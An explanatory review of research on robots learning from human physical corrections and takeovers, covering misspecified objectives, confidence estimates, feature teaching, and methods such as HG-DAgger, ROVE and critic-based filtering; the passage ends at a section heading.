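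In a simulation with a Franka Emika arm and fifteen simulated people, the robot received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings of its own movements. It did significantly better than other neural network methods given the same number of inputs. Its regret was not significantly different from that of a method that was given the relevant features in advance (p = 0.548), though this does not prove that the two are equally good. The simulation measured how well the robot learned the task overall, not how many accidental lessons the network picked up.

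Wang drops the altered copies and compares the correction only with the movement it replaced, but adds evidence from the moments before the correction. If people step in once a movement has become bad enough, its value was probably falling beforehand, so each of those moments should score higher than the one after it. This evidence can't contain a slip of the person's hand, because nobody had touched the arm yet. Wang does not discuss this advantage for avoiding unintended learning.

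Wang tested these temporal preferences on people's corrections of a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. One test used KL divergence to measure how well the learned values identified the person's intended goal on a grid of positions one centimetre apart. KL divergence is zero when the robot's probabilities match the target exactly. Comparing successive moments before the correction gave 0.159. Comparing the corrected and original movements as wholes gave 0.703, but comparing them at thirty matching points gave 0.073. The best method was therefore the one that inferred the most from the correction, because it treats the corrected movement as better at all thirty points.

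That result probably depends on the task. The goal was a position on a table, and almost every part of a correction towards it helps show where it is. The features described how directly and consistently the arm moved towards the goal, and included nothing like the cup's tilt that people could disturb by accident. In a second test, the task was to predict how soon the person would step in, and the moments before the correction were more useful than the correction itself. A model that used both did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it had not trained on. Wang has not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is unknown whether people would need to correct such a robot less often.

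## What if the correction concerns something the robot cannot represent?

A robot can ignore every accidental change and still learn the wrong thing if the person meant to change a feature that its objective lacks. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup at an angle, and its objective has only one feature, the cup's distance from the table. Someone turns the robot's hand to bring the cup upright, which also raises or lowers the cup slightly. The robot can take only the change in height into account, so it changes its table weight, although the person had no complaint about the height. One-at-a-time learning doesn't help, because the table feature is always the one that changed most.

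Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. With the ordinary update rule, the robot learned table weights that nobody had asked for and its path began to oscillate, which gave the person a second fault to correct.

A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it can represent. In this example, it contains every possible table weight and nothing else. The space is misspecified if what the person wants lies outside it. Designers can't rule this out by planning more carefully, because someone who builds household robots doesn't know which of an owner's possessions are fragile or how the owner likes them handled.

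### Why tracking uncertainty is not enough

A robot that tracks its uncertainty can make the same mistake, because Bayesian updating only compares the robot's hypotheses with one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot considers just two table weights, 0 and 1, and initially gives them equal probability. Someone straightens the cup, and the push is very unlikely under either weight, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the weight is 0 and 3 in 1,000 if it is 1. Because the robot's two probabilities have to add up to 100%, it now gives the weight of 1 a probability of 75%. After three such pushes, that rises to 96%. These probabilities don't show that both hypotheses explained the pushes badly.

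### Comparing a push with the smallest one that would do

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* first proposed a remedy in 2018. The remedy extends the earlier model of how people push with a number, β, for how closely their pushes suit their own objective:

P(push | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is again the score that the movement would get under the weights θ. Pushes are uninformative if β is zero, and only the best possible push is plausible if β is very large. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it from each push. Bobu and colleagues call this estimate the robot's situational confidence. It is high if some set of weights explains the push and low if the push looks random under all of them. A low estimate suggests that the person wants something the robot can't represent.

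Estimating β and the weights together would take too long while someone is pushing. The researchers therefore assume that the person first decides how to change the features and then finds the least tiring push that does it. The robot measures how much its features changed, searches for the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount, and compares the two:

confidence = k / [2λ(‖push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)]

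Here ‖push‖ is the size of the push, k is its number of dimensions, and λ sets how much people are assumed to mind the effort. If k = λ = 1 and the push has size 5, the confidence is 1 / [2(25 − 24.01)], or 0.51, when a push of 4.9 would have been enough. It drops to 1 / [2(25 − 1)], or 0.02, when a push of 1 would have been enough.

Someone who wants the cup lower pushes mostly downwards, so little force is wasted. If they are straightening the cup instead, most of their force goes into turning it, and a light push from above would have changed its height just as much. The robot can detect this wasted force even though it has no feature for the cup's angle.

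Because the formula squares the forces, pushing harder also lowers the confidence. Doubling both forces in the first case, to 10 and 9.8, reduces it from 0.51 to 0.13, although the person wasted the same share of their effort.

A confidence of 0.51 means little on its own. To interpret such numbers, the researchers recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct. They then looked at which confidence values occurred when the robot had the relevant feature and which occurred when it lacked it. From these records the robot calculates p, the probability that its features explain a new push, and scales the update:

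new weights = old weights + α × p × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

When p is 1, this is the all-at-once rule, and when p is 0, the robot learns nothing. Suppose that straightening the cup changes the table feature by +0.4 and the step size α is 0.5. The all-at-once rule adds 0.20 to the table weight, but with p at 0.1, the robot adds only 0.02. In the full method, p also depends on the size of the feature change and on the new weights, so the robot must solve the equation numerically.

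People often change several features at once, so the researchers calculate a separate confidence for each. In principle, this should also weaken some accidental lessons about features the robot can represent. If someone presses a cup down hard and tips it a little, a much smaller push would have tipped it just as far, so the robot's confidence about the tilt should be low.

### Testing the method on people's pushes

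To check the confidence measure, the researchers had twelve people correct a JACO arm carrying a cup. Participants intervened once during a movement to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The arm did not learn at this stage. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what the robot's confidence would have been with different sets of features, so the same push could be explained by one set but not by another.

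Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for unexplained pushes. These pushes still noticeably changed the robot's known features, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false from them.

This result compares averages, but a robot has to judge each push separately. Confidence varied widely among the explained pushes because some people corrected the arm more efficiently than others, so the robot will probably misjudge some of them. The researchers also used these recordings to set the probabilities for their user study, which involved the same type of arm and two of the same features. An engineer who added a new feature would first have to collect labelled pushes for it.

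In the user study, twelve other people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm while it learned. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. It had the feature that needed correcting in only one task of each pair. Participants did every task both with a fixed β, which gives the all-at-once rule, and with an estimated β. Nobody told them how either method worked, so their expectations are less likely to have affected the results than in the study of one-at-a-time learning. When the feature was missing, the researchers also asked them to correct any new faults.

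| Estimated β compared with fixed β | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights | Smaller (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Regret here means the gap between the features of the ideal path and those of the path the arm took. Over all four tasks, estimating β reduced regret (F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058). It also reduced the total movement of the weights, and this effect was much clearer (F(1,187) = 76.43, p < 0.0001). A large total means the weights swung back and forth as people corrected the robot, saw it go wrong elsewhere, and corrected it again. The study found no sign that caution slowed the robot down when it had the right feature, but twelve people are too few to rule out a small effect.

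Participants also noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046). The four survey questions on this asked, for example, whether they had to undo their own corrections and whether the robot had spoiled something that was already right. That F value would give a p-value of about 0.02 with those degrees of freedom, so one of the published figures is probably wrong, but the difference would be significant either way. Bobu and colleagues give only one result for each group of questions, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the benefit came from the tasks with a missing feature.

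Participants' ratings of whether the robot had done the task as they wanted did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.348), nor did their ratings of whether it understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). This fits with how the method works, since it keeps the robot from learning something false about the table but teaches it nothing about the angle of the cup.

### When the wrong feature fits

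The method fails when a feature the robot has happens to change along with one it lacks. This failure appeared in an experiment that used full demonstrations rather than pushes. Twelve people guided the arm from a cupboard shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their body. The robot had features for movement efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from a person. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every objective it could represent.

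From another starting position, some people's paths avoided both the laptop and their body, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these people wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other people's paths avoided their body but ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low. Its confidence was also low when the researchers combined all twelve demonstrations, but avoiding the laptop still ranked slightly above the other explanations.

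The comparison with the smallest push probably has the same weakness. If the easiest way to move a cup away from someone's chest is also the easiest way to move it away from the laptop, the push will look efficient and the robot will learn from it. More varied evidence would help, but the robot may get only one push during a single movement.

The robot can also make the opposite mistake. In another test, the twelve people showed the arm how to carry the cup close to the table, and this time the robot had a feature for the objective. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the best path by that measure dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural. The robot interpreted these demonstrations as noisy, and it could not clearly identify the objective from the one that the researchers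 examined on its own, only from all twelve together.

Giving the robot many more features, or a more flexible model, would make gaps in what it can represent rarer but also harder to detect. The more explanations the robot has, the more likely one of them will fit a push by chance. Bobu and colleagues consider this the most important limitation of their method. With a flexible model, it takes more data both to learn an objective and to detect that the right one is missing.

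### What caution costs

When a robot discounts a push, the person is largely back to using an impedance-controlled arm. They may respond by pushing harder, which could make the robot discount their pushes even more because the formula penalises strength.

The method also can't distinguish a person who wants something unfamiliar to the robot from one who pushes in an unexpected way. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence can come from a poor model of how people push as well as from a missing feature. A robot may therefore learn less from someone with a tremor, or from a first-time user, than from an expert who wants the same thing. The study doesn't show how large this effect would be, because all its participants were between 18 and 30 and most had technical training.

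The researchers also suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could respond to low confidence by stopping to ask what the person meant. They suggest that it may be appropriate for a robot to ignore a push it can't explain and carry on if it works close to a person and receives only occasional corrections. That would be a poor choice if the person was pushing the arm away from their face. Asking seems better in such cases, but it helps only if the robot can use the answer.

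### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes a robot that stops updating its weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature when its confidence falls below a threshold. The person does this with feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the robot about a laptop, the person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it outwards until it is far enough away. For the angle of a cup, they start with the cup upside down and turn it upright.

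The person never has to assign a number to the feature, which people do unreliably. The robot assumes only that the feature decreases along each trace, and that all the traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. Every pair of points along a trace provides a comparison, so a trace with 39 points, the average length in one of the experiments, provides 741. The robot trains a small neural network on these comparisons, adds the network's output to its objective as a new feature with a weight of zero, and then reconsiders the original push. It now has a feature that can explain the push, and it updates only that feature's weight.

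The researchers first taught a JACO arm themselves. Ten traces were enough for the robot to learn most of six features well, including the distance from a table, the angle of a cup and a comfortable distance from a person. The robot learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which involved avoiding two objects and, to a lesser extent, the space between them.

They then compared feature teaching with a neural network that learned the missing part of the objective from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, both methods started with two features and lacked a third. Feature teaching produced a more accurate objective at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations (F(1,595) = 335.53, p < 0.0001). The demonstrations were longer than the traces, so a shortage of recorded points does not explain the network's worse results. But the traces conveyed only the missing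 feature, whereas a demonstration has to convey both what matters and how much it matters.

In a user study, twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features to a simulated arm, because the pandemic prevented the researchers from using the real one. They dragged the arm with a cursor and gave ten traces for each feature. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones, and the difference from the experts' was not significant (p = 0.0964), though the researchers expect novices to do somewhat worse. Objectives built on the participants' features were more accurate than those the network had learned from expert demonstrations (F(1,62) = 41.25, p < 0.0001). An expert still provided the corrections that taught the robot how to weigh these features against the others.

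*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. The person teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates the task. This usually worked better than learning everything from demonstrations, but the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

In the twelve-person study, the researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them what it looked like. Someone who grabs a robot's arm at home would have to work out what the robot was missing. They might know only that the movement made them uncomfortable, and *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* acknowledges that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

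The robot can help by telling the person where it is uncertain. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks at how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If the person always keeps a cup upright but carries it at different heights, the robot treats the angle as settled and the height as unclear. It then explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a user study with a real Franka arm, the robot recovered people's objectives significantly better this way than by asking at random or collecting more data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of uncertainty to choose which movements a person should compare.

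These methods deal with features that the robot has but has too little information about. *Asking Smarter Questions* assumes that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, which could come from an engineer, earlier learning or a large language model given a description of the task. A language model might well include the angle of a cup, but if the angle isn't on the list, the robot can't ask about it.

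Teaching a robot a new feature can also cause unintended learning. The network in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* received the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, and the orientation of the robot's hand. Many of these numbers change together, so the network often relied on irrelevant ones. For their main results, the researchers avoided this by giving it only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. They also tried a procedure that chose between the two automatically. It chose correctly about 85% of the time, but when the choice was wrong, the robot learned the feature less well.

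### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

Feature traces share some of the ambiguity of pushes. The example movements that misled the networks in the cup-and-laptop test by Ngui and colleagues were feature traces. The researchers instead let the person correct the scene. The robot replays the same movement while the person rearranges the objects around it, until the movement becomes acceptable. The robot's speed, posture and path stay the same, so only the object that the person moved can explain why they now accept the movement.

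The researchers do this in extended reality, with a virtual robot and virtual objects, so the person can safely start with the arm right above a laptop. The person can also replace an empty cup with a full one to show that the difference matters.

The only network that learned well from these edits represents each object by its position relative to the robot's hand. For this network, moving the laptop to the left is the same as moving the hand to the right, so it can learn the same feature from either kind of correction. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* received too little information about the scene to learn the feature from edits. Two networks that also used the relations between objects learned to keep the robot away from the laptop, but by too wide a margin.

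The two networks that related objects to each other did better when a preference depended on what the robot was carrying. Ngui and colleagues wanted the robot to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. In this test they moved the robot rather than the objects, and gave it equal numbers of ordinary traces with the open cup and "no preference" traces with the closed cup. The older network had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned to avoid the laptop in both cases. The other two made almost no errors with the closed cup. They could do this only because the researchers had labelled each object by hand as open or closed, so a robot without such labels would again have a misspecified hypothesis space.

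There is no evidence yet that other people can use scene edits as well as the researchers can. The researchers plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. Even a careful edit leaves some ambiguity, because moving a laptop changes its distance from the cup and the table's edge as well as from the robot. Scene edits also can't express a preference about the movement itself, so a person who wants the robot to hold a cup upright would still have to turn its hand.

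## What does a neural network policy absorb when a person takes over?

A network's parameters are hard to interpret, so to find out what a takeover taught the network, an engineer has to look at the training examples the takeover produced and how training uses each one.

At each step of a run, software records what the robot sensed, what action it performed, and whether that action came from the policy or the person. Between rounds, developers usually retrain the network on these recordings and the original demonstrations.

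Suppose a robot that works at 10 steps a second needs 120 steps to pick up a mug and put it away. At step 40 it starts to close its gripper beside the handle. A person takes over one second later, at step 50, backs the gripper off, grasps the mug properly and hands back control at step 80 for the robot to finish the task. The recording contains 10 steps of the mistake, 30 steps of human control and 80 steps in which the robot did well. Real delays vary, partly because people tend to wait until the robot has stopped making progress (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-OIL*).

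### Copying, weighting and comparing

Most of the older methods train the network by imitation, which makes each recorded action more probable in the situation where it occurred. If the developers use the whole recording, the network also becomes more likely to close the gripper beside the handle, because imitation treats those 10 steps like any others.

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by copying only the person's steps. It is a version of DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert supplies the right actions for situations the learner's own policy gets into. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to step in. The network trains on steps 50 to 80 and not on the mistake. But it also gets no example of the right action at step 40, unless the original demonstrations contain one.

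Discarding the robot's steps also discards the 80 good ones. Intervention Weighted Regression, which Mandlekar and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the robot's steps but gives the person's more weight. If the person's 30 steps count for half of the training, the share of the 10 mistaken steps falls from 8.3% to 5.6%, which dilutes the mistake without removing it. Sirius, from 2023, also lowers the weight of the steps just before a takeover. This comes closer to filtering, but the developers have to guess how long before the takeover the mistake began. If they lower the weight of the last second and the person took two seconds to react, half of the mistaken steps keep their normal weight.

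*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) lists these two methods among those that do not use the robot's own data, but Teegavarapu and colleagues describe Sirius as weighting both the person's steps and the robot's.

More recent methods often treat a takeover as a preference. While the person steers, the software keeps running the policy and records what the robot would have done. Each situation s then comes with two actions: the person's action, a⁺, and the robot's rejected proposal, a⁻. Cai and colleagues train the policy π to reduce

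loss = −log σ(β × [log π(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the training separates the two actions. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more probable relative to the robot's. Mehta and Losey use the same kind of comparison to learn an objective, but here it changes the policy directly.

| Rule | Steps 40–50, the mistake | Steps 50–80, the takeover |
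|---|---|---|
| Copy everything | Copies them | Copies them |
| HG-DAgger | Leaves them out | Copies them |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Copies them with less weight | Copies them with more weight |
| Sirius | Marks them down | Copies them with more weight |
| Preference | Makes no comparison, because the person offered no alternative | Prefers the person's actions to the robot's proposals |

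Some other methods penalize whatever led up to the takeover. But all the rules in the table treat the person's actions from step 50 onwards as good examples, and several give those actions more weight than anything else in the recording.

### The jolt at the handover

A robot's first movement under human control may be one that nobody intended. Suppose an operator wearing a sensor glove takes over a robot hand that is gripping a drill. If the operator's own hand is open and the software switches straight from the policy's commands to the glove's, the robot's fingers spring open. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a gesture jump. It looks like a human action in the recording, so HG-DAgger would train the policy to copy it, and a weighting method would give it extra weight.

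To prevent the jump, Li and colleagues transfer only the operator's fingertip movements after the takeover begins. If the operator keeps still, so does the robot's hand. They tested this on a two-armed robot with 21 joints in each hand, using 30 takeovers per method on each of two tasks. When the robot was holding a bread clip, the average jump in the joint commands fell from about 0.044 to 0.00007. Direct switching often made the robot drop its tool or let go of the drill's trigger.

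The new method also helped operators who were already in control. In ten trials of sorting small parts, they retried a grasp once, compared with eight times under ordinary remote control. But they pressed the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten under ordinary control, because the fingers responded slightly differently from what they were used to.

Li and colleagues then retrained a VLA on one hour of corrections mixed with the 20 hours of demonstrations it had already learned from. Over three long tasks, with ten test runs per policy on each task, this worked 19% better on average than adding an hour of new demonstrations. The best results generally came from corrections in which the policy stayed in charge and the person only added small adjustments. The researchers did not train a policy on takeovers that contained jumps, so the experiment doesn't show how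 much of a jump a network would absorb. They acknowledge that their corrections still contain poor recoveries and panicky movements, which the network copied.

Smoothing the switch leaves another problem. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) points out that operators may first move to match the robot's pose, and that this movement also ends up in the correction data. In its method, the operator lines up with the robot before taking over, and the system then blends the policy's hand commands with the operator's over two seconds. In the mug example, the blend would last until step 70, so the robot's hand would follow a mixture of the two for two thirds of the takeover.

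The problem gets worse when the person has to control a whole humanoid body. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, reports that even skilled operators hesitate, pull the robot's hand back or spend time getting used to its posture. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and distinguishes it from the recovery that follows. If adaptation lasted one second in the mug example, a third of the human steps would mostly show the robot how to hesitate.

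The developers trained one policy on such takeovers with HG-DAgger. On both of their tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, this policy did worse than the one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often moved hesitantly. This is unusually direct evidence that a network can pick up the manner of a correction along with its purpose. The evidence comes from the developers of a competing method, but they used the same robot, type of network and takeovers for both methods.

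### How good are the corrections themselves?

To find out whether people might still correct a robot well once they have settled in, Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people with remote-control experience supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks that involved lifting, moving or assembling objects. The participants watched the arm from two camera angles and took over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions. The researchers recorded about 200,000 steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

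The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task until it performed well, and used its estimates to judge every action. They scored an action by how long the task would take afterwards:

score = steps to the goal after this action ÷ steps to the goal after the best action

A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Actions during takeovers averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations by the same kind of people. In 83.0% of takeovers, the robot approached the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30.1% it ended up further away.

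The person's action was better than the robot's proposed action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, and the low end is barely better than chance. A takeover can still be worthwhile if a few good actions free a stuck robot, but a method that treats the person's action as better at every step would often be wrong.

The scores measure only speed, so they count a careful detour as a mistake, although people had little reason to make one in these tasks. The scores also depend on the reference policy's estimates, which may be less accurate in the awkward positions where takeovers begin. Some of the clumsiness may come from the controls, since participants could only move the arm in three directions and open or close the gripper. But people who had never steered a robot would probably do worse than these participants.

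Some of the differences were habits rather than errors. By the end of training, the robot's own actions scored at least as well as the person's in the same situations, although people and robot had similar success rates of about 70% to 80%. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the people and the robot had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor who usually grasps from the right may interrupt a robot that would have succeeded from the left. A network that copies both solutions may switch between them when it should commit to one.

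Copying works well enough when the corrections are good. In another test, the researchers replaced the person with simulated supervisors of varying skill. HG-DAgger was competitive with more complicated methods when the supervisors never failed, but it fell behind as the supervisors got worse.

### Recovering from mistakes or avoiding them

Even a flawless takeover can teach the wrong habit. In the mug example, the person backs the gripper away and then grasps the handle. A network that copies this may learn to back away before every grasp, including those that are going well. It may also keep making the original mistake and get better at repairing it, because nothing in steps 50 to 80 shows it how to approach the handle at step 40.

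One remedy is to let people step in before the mistake. Cai and colleagues did this in a driving simulator. Their software predicts the car's path over the next second if it continues as it is, and draws that path on the screen. When the path leads into another car, the person can take over early.

An early takeover keeps the car out of the dangerous situation, so the recording contains no example of what to do there for the policy to imitate. Cai and colleagues therefore also apply the person's correction to the predicted situations. If the person brakes at step 50, training treats braking as better than the car's own action at step 50 and at each of the next four predicted steps.

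This deliberately makes one correction teach more than the person showed. It works only as long as the person would really have done the same thing in the predicted situations. The researchers express the trade-off as a bound on how far the car's expected performance can fall short of the person's:

shortfall = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

Here ε is the error from imperfect training, and δ_pref measures how often the person would have acted differently in the predicted situations. The last term, δ_dist, measures how much the situations in the training data differ from those the car will meet. Applying the correction further ahead reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In the driving tests, applying it four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best, and extending it too far reduced performance.

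With a real person supervising, the method completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, compared with 23% for Intervention Weighted Regression and 46% for the best competing method. In further tests with a simulated supervisor, the car completed 42% of drives when it copied only the actions the supervisor took, and 36% when it copied the supervisor's action in the predicted situations. The full method, which combines copying the actions the supervisor took with comparisons, reached 81%. Comparisons alone reached 4%, so the method still relies on the person's actions being worth copying. Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the best action and carries it out accurately, which the eight supervisors in the robot-arm study did not. All their experiments took place in simulation.

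*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a real robot arm. The operator wears a headset that overlays the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds on their view of the room. The policy produces a new plan every half second, even while the operator is in control, and the operator hands back control when the latest plan looks acceptable.

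In the mug example, the operator might see the bad grasp coming and take over from step 35 to step 65. The software would record plans at steps 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. It would treat the last plan as acceptable, because the operator let go after seeing it, and the other five as rejected. It would compare each rejected plan with what the robot did over the following 1.5 seconds. For the plan from step 55, that period would include five steps after the operator let go, so a little of the robot's own movement would also count as preferred.

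The researchers tested the method on four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot into a pot and putting a lemon into a drawer. After five episodes with corrections, it succeeded in 70.3% of runs on average, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a VLA on three of the tasks, it succeeded in 76.9%, compared with 57.8% for HG-DAgger. But HG-DAgger's corrections came from operators who watched the robot without a headset and stepped in when something went wrong or seemed about to. The two methods therefore differed both in the timing of the corrections and in how the policy learned from them.

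A further experiment separated the two, using the smallest number of demonstrations for each task. Each policy still learned from five correction episodes. In the mixed sets, two of the five episodes included the preview.

| Success (%) | Copying, no preview | Copying, mixed | Copying, preview | Comparing, no preview | Comparing, mixed | Comparing, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 56 | 60 | 56 | 48 | 16 | 56 |
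| Towel | 48 | 52 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 68 |
| Carrot | 24 | 36 | 28 | 24 | 0 | 52 |
| Lemon | 20 | 60 | 36 | 16 | 12 | 40 |
| Average | 37 | 52 | 40 | 31 | 12 | 54 |

Each task figure comes from 25 runs, so a difference of four percentage points is a single run. Early corrections helped consistently only when the policy learned from comparisons. Copying a mixture of early and late corrections did nearly as well as comparing early ones, although copying uses no information about what the robot would have done. A policy that copies probably benefits from examples of both doing the task cleanly and recovering. It is less clear why the mixture worked so badly with comparisons. In situations that look alike, early and late corrections may favour opposite movements, such as moving towards the carrot and backing away from it.

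The timing of corrections had a clearer effect on the robot's habits. Jiang and colleagues counted how often robots made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, using ten successful runs for each combination of task, method and number of demonstrations. Policies trained on early corrections made these movements about a tenth as often. The difference appeared in every combination, whether the policy learned by copying or by comparing. Learning by comparing therefore doesn't filter out needless recovery by itself, and the policy learns to prefer backing away if the corrections mostly show people doing that.

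### Judging each step by its results

To filter out a person's bad steps, a robot needs some standard besides whether a person took them. Several recent systems use a critic, a second network that estimates how well the task will go from a given situation.

*ROVE* deducts one point for each step and 500 for a failed run. It also deducts 500 for a takeover, but only at the end of the adaptation stage, when the person starts to make steady progress. Suppose that happens at step 60 in the mug example. The run loses 59 points from step 61 onward, but 574 from step 45 onward, because that total includes the takeover penalty. The critic therefore learns to rate situations like the mistake and the person's hesitant start as close to failure. Similar situations can turn out well or badly, so the training biases the critic's ratings towards the better outcomes to keep a few clumsy recoveries from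 making it rate a situation as hopeless.

The developers then use the critic to measure how much each stretch of movement improved the robot's chance of success. They label the best 30% as good and the rest as bad. The policy trains on all the labelled data, and at run time the software steers its output towards good movements and away from bad ones. The mistake and the hesitation stay in the training data as examples of what to avoid. As long as the critic is right, this steers the policy away from clumsy human steps as well as the robot's own errors.

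Over three rounds of takeovers and retraining, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. On average, the system did better than a version that discarded the low-rated stretches and copied the rest. It also beat Physical Intelligence's training recipe, which in this comparison treated everything a person did after the adaptation stage as good.

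The filter depends on where the developers place the 500-point penalty. In one test they moved it to the start of the takeover, so that the hesitant steps counted as part of the recovery. The robot then succeeded on the whiteboard task in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 13 of 20 for an otherwise identical system, a difference that could be due to chance. *ROVE* argues that it is safer to place the penalty too late than too early, since a late penalty only wastes some good recovery steps.

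Teegavarapu and colleagues use a critic differently. Their robot learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions to earn a reward of 1 for completing the task. It also receives a small bonus for every step a person takes during a takeover, which encourages it to explore what the person did without having to copy it exactly.

With an ordinary critic, this bonus would teach the robot to make mistakes. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%. At step 40, the 30 bonuses from the coming takeover are worth about 2.35, while completing the task at step 120 is worth 0.45. The critic would therefore assign a high value to the bad grasp, because it leads to the takeover.

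The researchers prevent this with two critics. The first learns only from the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first critic's estimate of all later rewards. A human action at step 60 therefore gains 0.1, and the mistake at step 45 gains nothing. In simulation, success stayed stable as the bonus varied from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew.

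This keeps the bonus away from the robot's mistake, but the person's good and clumsy steps all earn the same bonus, and the policy also copies each of them slightly. Bad steps lose their influence only gradually, as the task reward counts against them and takeovers become a smaller part of the data.

Dilution still beat simple copying. Four people supervised a simulated arm on two tasks with six learning methods, and this one had the highest success rate. The researchers also used it to improve a VLA on a two-armed robot, freezing the VLA's parameters and training a smaller network to adjust its actions. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 runs and poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten. A similar method without the bonus never succeeded with the backpack and succeeded three times with the coffee beans. People also steered for fewer of the training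 steps, 18.1% instead of 25.2% with the backpack and 10.7% instead of 23.8% with the coffee beans.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, combine reinforcement learning with comparisons. Their training pulls the robot's action towards the person's and away from the one the person rejected, and a gate sets the strength of the pull in each situation. In situations where a person took over, the gate learns to match

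gate = σ(Q(person's action) − Q(robot's current action))

where Q is the critic's estimate of how well the task will go after each action. If the person's action is much better, the gate opens wider. As the robot improves, the gate closes, so an old correction loses some of its force once the robot has found something better.

But the gate never closes completely. When the two actions are equally good, σ(0) is 0.5, so the pull continues at half strength. If the critic's estimates stay between 0 and 1, as the task reward alone would imply, the gate stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, and a bad human action would still pull on the policy more than a third as strongly as the best one. The task reward has to counteract the remaining pull, and without it the robot's success at pressing a bell fell from 100% to 34%.

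A real Franka arm pushed a ball successfully in 70% of runs and moved a sandbag in 68%. HG-DAgger's success rates were 26% and 12%, but it couldn't learn from the task reward, so its treatment of takeovers doesn't explain the whole gap. The evidence for the adjustable gate is weaker. When Mo and colleagues trained the gate towards a constant 0.5, the robot still pressed the bell every time, but took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4.

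A more informative test used deliberately crude takeovers. The operator only moved the robot out of danger, as an untrained person might pull an arm away from a vase, and didn't guide it towards the goal. With these takeovers, the method's success rate at moving the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%. A competing method, which also learns from the task reward but keeps its policy close to an imitation of the takeovers, fell from 66% to 30%.

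## When do people correct a robot, and what does their silence mean?

In the mug example, the person steered for 30 of the 120 steps and did nothing for the other 90, which HG-DAgger discards. That seems wasteful, because someone who watches a robot without correcting it presumably thinks it is doing well enough. Some learning methods therefore treat silence as approval.

This works only if the person would have stepped in had something been wrong. Let d be the chance that they correct a run that is going wrong, and u the chance that they correct one that is going well. By Bayes' rule, silence changes the odds that the run was wrong as follows:

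odds after silence = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − u)

If someone catches 90% of bad runs and interrupts 5% of good ones, the fraction is about 0.11, so their silence is strong evidence that a run was good. If they have left the room, d and u are both zero and the fraction is 1, so their silence is no evidence either way. The chance that an uncorrected run is wrong also depends on how often the robot fails. With the attentive supervisor, that chance is 3% if the robot fails a quarter of the time and 24% if it fails three quarters of the time.

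### Learning from being left alone

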